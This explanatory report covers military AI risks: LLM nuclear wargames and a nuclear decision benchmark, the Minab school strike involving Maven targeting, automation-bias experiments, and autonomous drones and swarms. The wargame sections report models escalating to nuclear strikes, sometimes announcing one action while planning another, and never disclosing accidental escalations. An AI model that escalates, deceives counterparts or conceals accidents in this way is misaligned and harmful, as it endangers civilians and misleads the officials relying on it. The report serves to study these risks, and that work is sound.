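A side won outright when its territorial lead reached five points. Otherwise, the game continued to a deadline or to a maximum of 40 turns.

The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions and saw a description of each action, but not the score Payne had given it. Complete surrender scored −95, a return to the positions before the crisis scored 0, and all-out conventional war scored 100. Nuclear signalling began at 125, with an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration. A tactical nuclear strike on a military target scored 450, a threat to destroy major cities 850, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres 1000.

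| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games with an action at 450 or above | Games with an action at 850 or above | Games reaching 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The wins leave out the games that models played against themselves.

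Payne writes that 95 per cent of games saw tactical nuclear use, but that figure may be too high because it covers every action that scored 450 or more, including the threats at 850 and 950. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* gives the same percentage for signalling. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75 per cent of games. Strikes were evidently common, but the exact share is uncertain.

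All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario whose prompt said that the side striking first would probably survive. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe action it had chosen.

No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions. The models took 268 actions at the nuclear level, including threats and strikes, and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only a quarter of them.

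Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but often went further than announced once nuclear weapons were involved. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, reaching 450 in one of six, but it reached 450 in every game with a deadline.

Payne suggests that training GPT-5.2 to avoid harmful answers made it less likely to escalate but did not rule escalation out, so it could still escalate when it faced certain defeat. He says nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. The games with deadlines also had different and often more frightening stories, so he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's.

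### A game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini

A model escalated in Regime Survival, a deadline game that lasted up to 20 turns. The prompt stated that each leader's opponent wanted to overthrow their government and that losing could mean prison or execution. It acknowledged the norm against using nuclear weapons but added that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation.

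On turn 17, GPT-5.2 announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and did so. On turn 18, it announced a nuclear threat but chose a conventional assault, which was a much lower step. On turn 19, it announced and chose an "Expanded Nuclear Campaign", which meant several tactical strikes and a threat of worse. An accident then raised this action by three steps, from a score of 725 to 1000, which meant an attack on the enemy's capital and population.

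GPT-5.2 gave tactical reasons for its choice. It was losing on "the only victory metric (territory)" and had one turn left after this one. It predicted that Gemini would expand its own use of nuclear weapons, and wrote that failing to match this would expose its government to coercion and a coup. It described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets" and wrote that they would avoid population centres.

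Gemini had predicted an all-out conventional attack, because GPT-5.2 had often done less than it announced and Gemini expected its own nuclear superiority to deter a nuclear strike.

Payne thinks GPT-5.2 used its reputation for restraint to surprise Gemini. But the record of turn 19 is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that GPT-5.2 escalated because it was losing and time was short. It announced the same action that it chose, and none of the reasons Payne quotes for that turn refers to deceiving Gemini. Those reasons are not conclusive, because although each model had to produce its assessment before its action, Payne acknowledges that a model's stated reasons may not be what determines its choice.

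The accident rule caused unintended escalations on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited the models to consider disclosing these accidents, but no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. The new channel between the United States and China for AI incidents can keep one side from mistaking an accident for a deliberate escalation only if the other side admits the accident.

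### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Payne's 21 games are too few to give reliable rates. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 answers for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by using separate multiple-choice questions instead of a game. Their team came from CSIS and Scale AI, one of the companies that Rivera and colleagues list as building military decision systems for the American government.

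Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Seventy-six are about escalation in a crisis, and the rest are about arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country that the model was advising and added sentences to make the situation sound more dangerous. They gave each version five times to each of eight American and Chinese models, with the options in random order.

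In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. No answer counted as correct. The main result was the average share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force, with each scenario weighted equally.

That share ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model recommended actual nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did.

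GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two studies, partly because a game offers many chances to strike. If a model had an independent 2 per cent chance of striking on each turn, it would strike at least once in about 26 per cent of 15-turn games (1 − 0.98^15). In Payne's study, GPT-5.2 deliberately chose a strike in at least four of its eight games with a deadline. Differences in the rules and stories probably explain much of the remaining gap.

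Models also contradicted themselves on the benchmark. A model's five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this on 42 per cent of questions and Gemini on 13 per cent. Some of this variation comes from the test itself, which used a setting that makes a model's output partly random and changed the order of the options each time. An adviser could choose a less random setting to make the model repeat one answer more often, but that would not show that the answer was good.

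The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the wording of the question did. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. This difference is not necessarily a bias, since countries have different nuclear policies, and some threaten to use nuclear weapons early in a war. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The added sentences had no significant effect on the other five models.

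Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it rejected arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models.

### What newer models changed

Nobody has run the 2023 models and their successors through the same nuclear game, so the studies cannot show whether models have become more or less likely to use nuclear weapons. The change in how they play is clearer. The models in Payne's study predicted their opponents' actions, kept track of broken promises and sometimes announced one action while planning another. Their reasons resemble those in books on nuclear strategy and might persuade a tired official.

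Safety training has also turned out to be a less straightforward protection than it seemed in 2024. In the earlier experiment, models with safety training rarely or never used nuclear weapons, while one without it used them often. GPT-5.2 had such training and still chose nuclear strikes when it faced a deadline, though it tried to limit them. Payne expected newer versions to replace all three of his models soon, and those versions may behave differently.

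### Whether the game or the model causes escalation

In Payne's game, the side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory, and territory decides the winner. The scoring includes damage to military forces but not civilian deaths. A model that uses a nuclear weapon may therefore be playing well. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) uses an even simpler game, in which only one of two countries has nuclear weapons and launching them wins. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine models in the study played when the same decision was a move in an academic game.

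League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, came closer to testing whether the objective is responsible. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries and let them set their own goals. The players avoided war, and they avoided it again after one side received more nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

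This supports the view that models escalate because the game gives them something to win. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they let the players describe their own moves, whereas Payne's models chose from a list. League and Dawson say they do not know which difference mattered.

The rival explanation is training data. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whom League and Dawson quote, argue that models learn from writing that contains much more about threats and deterrence than about ending a crisis. Rivera and colleagues had suggested something similar. Both explanations could be true. Claude and GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when there was no deadline, even though Payne's game had the same rules for every model, so the models themselves must matter too. An experiment could separate the two causes by running several models through hundreds of games and changing only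 the stated objective.

The prompts also influenced the players. Payne describes Gemini as a "madman" that treated unpredictability as a strategy. But the profile of one of the two leaders called him unpredictable, dramatic and cunning, and some of Gemini's remarks about its own style closely follow that description. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own pattern. This is a reasonable answer, but 14 games per model are too few to settle how much the profile contributed. The language of the prompt can also matter. According to Jensen and colleagues, Touchent found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

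A fair test would also compare the models with people playing the same game. Human players know that nobody will die, and League and Dawson say that wargames push players towards action in a way that real life does not. Some of the models' apparent recklessness may therefore be normal behaviour in a game. However, Rivera and colleagues cite research in which people in similar games tended to be more cautious than the models. Neither Payne nor the benchmark team gave their scenarios to human players, so the size of any difference is unknown.

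The games are therefore weak evidence of how likely a model would be to start a real nuclear war, and no state is known to have given a model the authority to launch nuclear weapons. They are better evidence that a model's behaviour can change sharply with its objective and its deadline. A government that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended scenarios would have thought it very cautious, and would not have seen how it behaved under a deadline.

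### Models as advisers

A model with no authority to launch can still affect a nuclear decision, even when the process satisfies a promise of human control. Suppose an official asks a model to summarise an unfolding crisis and propose three responses. The model's output determines which reports come first and how certain they sound. If all three responses involve force, the leader may never discuss waiting or calling the other government. An unchecked claim that the chance to act will end within an hour could rush the leader.

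Rivera and colleagues thought models were more likely to be used for advice than given authority to act. Advice also seemed safer to them, but they warned that automation bias could leave the model making the decisions in practice. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing systems could contribute to a nuclear war by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and overloading decision-makers with information. Tong Zhao of Princeton University, quoted in Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, expects military planners to have stronger reasons to rely on AI when they have very little time. GPT-5.2 also escalated most when time was short, so officials might rely on such a model just when its advice is most aggressive.

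The unstable answers in the benchmark matter here too, because an official who asks a question once sees one confident recommendation and no sign that asking again might have produced a different one. Asking five times would reveal the disagreement, but few people would think to do that in an emergency.

Advice from a model could also make leaders more careful, for example by reminding an exhausted cabinet of an option it had forgotten. In the benchmark, Gemini recommended no escalation in 58 per cent of its answers. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, because these experiments did not measure what people do after reading a model's advice.

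To find that out, researchers would have to put people in the same simulated crisis and assign them at random to different kinds of help. Some would work alone, some would receive advice from human staff, and others would use a model. The comparison with human staff is important because generals and ministers also give aggressive advice. The experiment would need to measure:

- how severe the final decision was, and whether the person would have made the same one before seeing the advice
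- which options the person considered, and which ones the adviser had left out
- how long the person took, and how much time they believed they had
- how likely they thought an enemy attack was, before and after the advice
- whether they noticed a false report or a bad recommendation that the researchers had planted

The last of these would show whether human approval works as a check. Researchers should also vary the deadline and the tone of the advice, and test the complete system officials would use. Jensen and colleagues point out that a model given its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the basic version. They also call for studies of people and models working together, and for experts to answer the same scenarios as a baseline.

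Such an experiment would need many participants. If 10 per cent of people chose a nuclear threat without a model's advice and 15 per cent did so with it, detecting that difference reliably would take about 680 people in each group by the usual statistical standards. Few governments could spare that many senior officials. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed members of the British parliament about automated threats, but a survey takes much less time than a simulated crisis. Most participants would probably have to be students, junior officers or members of the public, who might trust a model more or less than a president would.

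## The Minab school strike and AI-assisted targeting

In February 2026 the American military used a decision-support system to help choose targets in the American and Israeli war against Iran. On the 28th, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The provincial governor said the strike happened at 10.45 am, an hour after the bombing of Iran began, going by the times in Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026).

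The Pentagon has investigated the strike, but in October 2026 officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Bloomberg interviewed officials involved in the inquiry, and the Los Angeles Times published Bloomberg's account in September as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Satellite images show what the school looked like, and public testimony links the strike to an American attack. Nearly all information about what happened inside the American military comes from anonymous officials who said they could share only part of what they knew.

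A United Nations fact-finding mission of independent experts also reported in September, concluding that the missiles had been aimed at the school building and had not strayed from the naval base, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. This does not mean that anyone knew children were inside. The mission found that the United States had attacked recklessly, "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" (quoted in The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). It found reasonable grounds to call the attack a war crime, a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, so the mission had to judge the attackers' state of mind without hearing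 from them. The US government rejects the report.

### Casualties

Nobody has published a final count. Minab's prosecutor reported 156 dead, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents. Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* gives this figure alongside an earlier one of 168, which Iranian state media also used. Independent investigators cited by Shalev counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. The UN mission attributed at least 178 deaths that day to two American strikes. Of these deaths, 22 were in the town of Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 in Minab. The United States denies carrying out the Lamerd strike.

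Some reports give higher death tolls. Middle East Eye's *UN investigates strike on Iranian girls' school* reports at least 175 deaths, and Bloomberg reported nearly 200 in June but more than 150 in September. The figures of 156 and 157 are probably the best available, because they agree closely and the prosecutor's includes a breakdown that others can check.

### How the school became a target

The building had once been part of the naval compound, and American intelligence listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Amnesty's satellite images show that a wall separating the building from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, commercial images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

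An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019, according to an earlier Bloomberg report that the Los Angeles Times published as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The analyst recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to MIDB, the official target database. Other reviews of the building followed over the next few years, but nobody corrected the entry. Bloomberg's sources are anonymous, but the New York Times had separately reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person.

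MIDB dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in updates. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, said MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies". Its replacement is years behind schedule. MIDB also holds the lists of places the military must not strike, so it was supposed to protect the school, but it described the school as a military site.

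Correcting such entries takes time. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, American intelligence needed more than a year to update several thousand targets there. Before the war with Iran, planners had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to Bloomberg reporting recounted in The New Indian Express.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That is the pace of the strikes, not the time anyone spent checking a target, because teams work in parallel and armed forces prepare many targets long before a war. If 50 teams had shared 1,000 targets over three 12-hour days, each team would have had 108 minutes per target. The 86-second figure is therefore not comparable to the 20 seconds that Israeli officers in Gaza reportedly spent on each suspect.

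Preparing targets early leaves more time to check them, but also more time for the information to go out of date. If an analyst needed an hour to compare each target with recent images, about 42 analysts working eight-hour shifts could check 1,000 targets in three days. That would have been a small effort for an operation of this size, and the images needed to check the Minab target already existed.

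The job of the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams included such checks. According to Michigan Public (2026), the teams helped commanders to confirm that targets were military and to list schools and other protected sites. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the teams by about 90 per cent, and Bloomberg reports that the team at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fell from ten people to one. Nobody from the teams reviewed the Minab site. Officials in the inquiry blamed this partly on the lack of staff and partly on a decision to keep the teams out of planning. Such a review was routine but not compulsory, and nobody knows whether it would have caught the mistake.

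### What Maven did and what people decided

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs, including satellite images and other intelligence, into a single view for commanders. Officers use it to find, rank and assign targets and to coordinate operations. Anthropic and other companies also supply the Pentagon with AI models. When the war began, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a dispute over military uses of Anthropic's model Claude.

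The school was still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it was entered into Maven with other possible targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that staff used to spend hours preparing target lists and that Maven reduced much of the work to minutes. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally review a target before an attack. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people make the final decision on what to strike and when.

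The Pentagon also says that Maven does not independently select targets. That is true if selecting means giving final approval, but software that ranks targets influences which ones reach a commander. There is no public evidence that Maven attacked the school on its own, and several people reviewed the target before the strike.

The reviewers could catch a wrong label only if they had information from outside the database that produced it. Suppose five of 1,000 targets are mislabeled and each of four reviewers would independently notice half of the mistakes. On average, about 0.3 mislabeled targets would get through (5 × 0.5⁴). If all four reviewers relied on the same database entry, all five would get through. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the school's military label stayed high at every stage of review, as one would expect if the reviewers shared a source. Two missile-warning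 sensors that depend on the same software can share an error in the same way.

Bloomberg's sources said some staff at Central Command also expected Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence, but could not explain why staff expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users' understanding of a tool often comes to differ from the contract.

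Palantir's reply is reasonable about the wrong entry, because the company did not write it, but it does not address the expectation itself. A tool that gathers 150 sources into one clean display can easily give the impression that it has compared them. Someone needed to tell users that it had not, and it is unclear whether anyone did.

### Experiments on automation bias

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied how people respond to such tools. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants then received a suggestion, described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little about AI tended to overtrust it, and this tendency levelled off among those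 who knew the most.

If the same is true of officers, a short introduction to Maven could make them trust it too much before longer experience corrects that trust. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through training. Their participants were also members of the public, who had no legal responsibility for a strike.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues ran a harsher test in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Across two experiments, more than 500 people saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then had to recall how one image had been marked and decide whether to fire at it. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answers. When the robot disagreed, they did so in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than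 guessing. The images went by too fast for participants to be certain, so they had some reason to want help, but they had no evidence that the robot was reliable.

In both experiments the danger was that people would accept a wrong suggestion. At Minab, some staff apparently also took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was sound. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) studied a mistake closer to that one. They gave students a simulated flying task, with or without a computer that usually alerted them to important events. When the computer failed to give an alert, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time. Students without it responded correctly to the same events 97 per cent of the time, because they were watching the instruments themselves.

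None of these experiments involved trained targeting staff working with Maven, so their percentages do not apply to Central Command. But the results make the anonymous officials' account of overreliance more plausible.

### What changed after the strike

Cooper told Congress in May that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, and promised to be open about the inquiry's findings. Central Command has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran, but in July he said he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

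The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report, says that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven system. Maven can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still cannot correct the official database. Analysts also receive more public information about civilian activity, and Central Command has tightened the rules for refreshing old targets. One person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had caught some anomalies, but nobody has published how many they miss.

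Using more AI to check targets makes sense. A program that compares 1,000 targets with public maps does not get tired, and it could probably have found a school with a football pitch. If five of the targets are wrong, and the program catches four of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the rest, it would flag about 54 targets, only four of them correctly. That is acceptable here because a false alarm only means that someone has to check the target again.

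The fifth wrong target would be among the 946 or so that the program did not flag. If officers stopped examining those, as the students in the flying task stopped watching their instruments, they could miss some mistakes that people used to catch. Central Command could guard against this by sending a random sample of unflagged targets to analysts who work from fresh images and do not see the existing label. These checks would also help it learn how often its database is wrong.

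That error rate is missing from the debate. Cooper told a senator that the military was not investigating reports of civilian casualties outside Minab, according to Reason's *The U.S. Government's Shifting Excuses for Bombing a School in Iran* (2026). Without a count of other mistakes, nobody can say whether AI made each strike more or less likely to be wrong. AI did help the military prepare targets faster, and if the share of wrong labels stays the same, hitting twice as many targets doubles the number of mistaken strikes.

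### The same mistake against a nuclear power

The Minab strike shows that an old error can pass through an AI system and several human reviews and end in a precise attack on the wrong building. It is not an example of military AI nearly causing a catastrophe, because the death toll was far below the threshold for one and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Against a nuclear-armed state, the same failure could lead to an unintended strike on nuclear weapons. A database might still list a depot as holding ordinary missiles years after its owner had moved nuclear ones there. The state would see an accurate strike on its nuclear forces, and the accuracy would make it harder to believe that the attacker didn't know the missiles were nuclear. The UN experts had months to study the evidence and concluded that the school building was the intended target. A government under attack would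 have much less time to investigate why its missiles were hit.

A partial precedent predates the military's use of this kind of AI. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had identified the wrong building, and American databases did not show the embassy's new address. China, a nuclear power, did not accept that the bombing was an accident. It protested and suspended some talks with the United States but did not use force.

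This suggests that a mistaken strike on a nuclear-armed state need not lead to war, even when that state thinks the strike was deliberate. But China was not fighting the United States in 1999, its nuclear forces were not at risk, and President Clinton apologised within days. Bloomberg's sources said some Pentagon staff knew within hours of the Minab strike that the United States was responsible, but more than seven months later the US government had still not said so.

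## Autonomous drones, swarms and the treaty talks

On 6 July 2026 Russian forces launched about six small drones at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 km from the front line. One missed and hit a block of flats, and the explosion killed three people sheltering nearby, Oleksiy Svirin, Roman Karpiy and Tetiana Bubynets. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the operators had no radio link to the drones, and onboard software chose what to attack. Nobody approved the drone's final choice, unlike at Minab, where several people had reviewed the target before the missiles hit it.

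### How the drone chose its target

People picked the petrol station and launched the drones towards it, so some reports go too far in saying that no human was involved. The drone navigated using stored images of the terrain, then looked for a type of object it had learned to recognise, most likely propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to steer around a building near the station. The software may therefore have recognised the object it was looking for but flown badly, as a human pilot might have.

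The first sign of autonomy was that the drones had no antennas for receiving commands. This shows that nobody was steering them at the end of their flight, but a weapon flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need a radio link either. Investigators found stronger evidence in two of the drones, which carried a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that shops sell to students and start-ups from $249. The data on it was not encrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read the code that listed what the drone should attack.

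All these accounts come from one New York Times investigation, published on 24 August, which relied heavily on Ukrainian officers and investigators. Ukraine has an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians, and the code does not appear to be public. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was its product, but photographs cannot show what software it ran. The drone probably chose its own target, but it is less certain that it was aiming at the propane tanks.

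Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Maas and colleagues cite a UN report suggesting that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had earlier attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya without human control.

### Terminal guidance, target selection and swarms

In terminal guidance, an operator finds and marks a target, and software steers the drone for the last seconds of the flight. The drone can keep going after jamming cuts the radio link. Russia and Ukraine both use this routinely. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human decides whether to use it.

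With autonomous target selection, the operator chooses an area and a category of target, and the software chooses the individual target. Such weapons existed before the war in Ukraine. Dozens of countries have for years defended their warships with guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, and a 2017 survey counted 49 deployed systems able to select and attack targets without an operator. But mistakes are more likely to kill bystanders when a weapon searches a city, as the Zaporizhzhia drone did, than when a ship's gun searches for fast objects over open water.

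In a coordinated swarm, drones exchange information and divide the work among themselves. Israel used drone swarms to find and strike targets in Gaza in 2021, according to Maas and colleagues. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling more than 200 drones that could reportedly plan their own routes when jammed. Nobody has independently verified this claim, which is about planning routes rather than choosing whom to attack.

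The drones at Zaporizhzhia transmitted no radio signals, so they probably flew as a group without coordinating. Flying without radio protects drones from jamming but makes it hard for them to avoid attacking the same target twice. Large swarms would need a solution to this problem on a battlefield full of jammers.

### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

An attack with 10,000 piloted drones would need thousands of willing pilots, but one person could in principle launch any number of autonomous weapons. Some campaigners therefore regard swarms as potential weapons of mass destruction.

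The physicist Anthony Aguirre, whom Maas and colleagues cite, has estimated what such an attack would cost. He assumes that each drone costs $100 and that half of the drones succeed, each causing one casualty. An attack with 100,000 casualties would therefore need 200,000 drones, which would cost $20 million. He doubles this to allow for delivery. The total of $40 million is within the range of estimates for the cost of one North Korean nuclear warhead, $18 million to $53 million.

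Aguirre's unit price looks low. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module from $150 and says it adds 10 to 20 per cent to the cost of a drone, which implies that a drone costs roughly $750 to $1,500. The table shows what it would take to kill a million people, the threshold for a catastrophe, if each successful drone killed one person and delivery still doubled the cost.

| Price of a drone | Share that succeed | Drones needed | Total cost |
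|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | 2 million | $400 million |
| $1,000 | 50% | 2 million | $4 billion |
| $1,000 | 10% | 10 million | $20 billion |
| $1,000 | 1% | 100 million | $200 billion |

The success rate would probably fall as an attack grew, because people would take shelter and defenders would have time to find a weakness that all the drones shared. Drones with larger weapons could each kill more people, but Maas and colleagues point out that the supply of explosives would then limit the attack.

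Transporting and preparing the drones would also be difficult. If each drone weighed 1 kg with its packaging, 10 million of them would weigh 10,000 tonnes and fill 500 lorries carrying 20 tonnes each. Small drones have short ranges, so the lorries would have to get close to the victims. If each drone took one minute to prepare, the job would keep about 80 people busy for a year. Even if one operator commanded the swarm, many other people would have to help and keep the plan secret.

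Maas and colleagues also doubted that industry could supply enough drones, citing a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 military attack drones over the following decade. That objection is now much weaker. Consumers bought around five million drones in 2020, and Britain plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, according to War on the Rocks (2026). The researcher Alexey Turchin suggested that drones would have to cost less than $1 each for a swarm to become a global catastrophic risk. That seems too strict, since many governments could afford the $4 billion in the second row.

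A rich state could therefore probably build such a swarm, but would have little reason to if it already had nuclear weapons. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thinks swarms could match the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki but not most modern nuclear weapons. The greater danger may be a government turning autonomous weapons on its own population, one of the exceptions Maas and colleagues leave open. Such a government would already control the territory, would face few defences and could kill over months or years. It would also need fewer willing soldiers.

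### Flash war

Autonomous weapons could also contribute to a catastrophe by starting a war. In a "flash war", opposing automated systems react to one another faster than people can intervene. Suppose two rival navies patrol a strait with armed drones:

1. A drone loses its satellite signal and strays towards the other fleet.
2. The fleet's software classifies it as an attacker and shoots it down.
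3. The other drones from the first navy return fire, as their programmers intended.
4. Automated defences on shore detect the shooting and join in.

If each reaction took two seconds, 150 could follow one another in the five minutes an officer might need to find out what was happening, even if every machine worked as its designers intended.

The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. A large automated sale of futures contracts had set off selling by other trading programs. The fall stopped after the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre used the crash as a warning about autonomous weapons.

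Comparing a flash war to a flash crash in financial markets exaggerates the danger in some ways. A trading program only has to send a message, whereas a drone has to fly to its target and a ship can run out of missiles. Combat therefore leaves more time to intervene, except in cyberspace, where an attack can move as quickly as a trade. As far as anyone knows, no country lets software launch nuclear weapons, so a flash war would become nuclear only if leaders decided to use them.

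In other ways, a flash war would be worse than a flash crash. An exchange can halt all trading and cancel some of the trades, but no authority can halt the weapons of two enemies, and nobody can undo the deaths. Trading programs also interact every day, so their owners can learn how they affect each other. Rival armed forces will not test their software together, so their systems may first interact during a crisis.

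No flash war has happened, so nobody can quantify the risk. A short local battle seems more likely than automatic escalation to nuclear war. But after such a battle, leaders would have to respond to sunken ships without knowing who had fired first or whether the other side had meant to fire.

A country could reduce the danger by limiting how many shots a system may fire before a person has to renew its permission. Commanders may resist such a limit if they think their enemy has none. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The document is not public, but according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, it says that the speed of war and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, which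 can be true today even if the doctrine is preparing for systems that do.

### Small groups with cheap weapons

The low price of the Zaporizhzhia drone's computer suggests that terrorists could afford this kind of weapon too. Nvidia says it does not sell the Jetson Orin in Russia, but admits that resellers offer it widely. Export controls offer little protection because neither the Missile Technology Control Regime nor the Wassenaar Arrangement covers the software that makes small drones autonomous, or the chips that run it. The Missile Technology Control Regime is strictest about systems that can carry 500 kg over 300 km, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and some civilian goods with military uses.

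Terrorists may also accept less precise weapons than armies do. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, argues that they are often willing to use imprecise weapons because they attack unprotected civilians. Free AI models that run on simple devices may be good enough for them. Fishman expects such attacks within a few years, but thinks that small, precise attacks get too little attention compared with scenarios of mass killing. He once led Facebook's work against terrorist groups, and he acknowledges a commercial interest in the subject because he now helps run a company that sells safety services to AI developers.

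The arithmetic supports his emphasis on small attacks. A group that can afford 100 drones could carry out a terrible attack, but the cheapest scenario involves two million drones, about 20,000 times as many. Maas and colleagues also doubt that a private group could prepare a global attack unnoticed. They are less sure about drones carrying chemical or biological agents, where the death toll would depend mostly on the agent.

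A small attack could still start a larger conflict if the victim blamed the wrong government, and cheap drones make that mistake easier. The V2U, another Russian drone that can choose targets, contains American, Japanese, Swiss and Chinese parts, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. The wreckage of a drone built from parts sold worldwide may reveal little about who sent it.

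### American rules

The main American policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force. It does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review many of them before development and again before use. Some are exempt from this review, including, according to Breaking Defense, supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles by firing at equipment rather than people.

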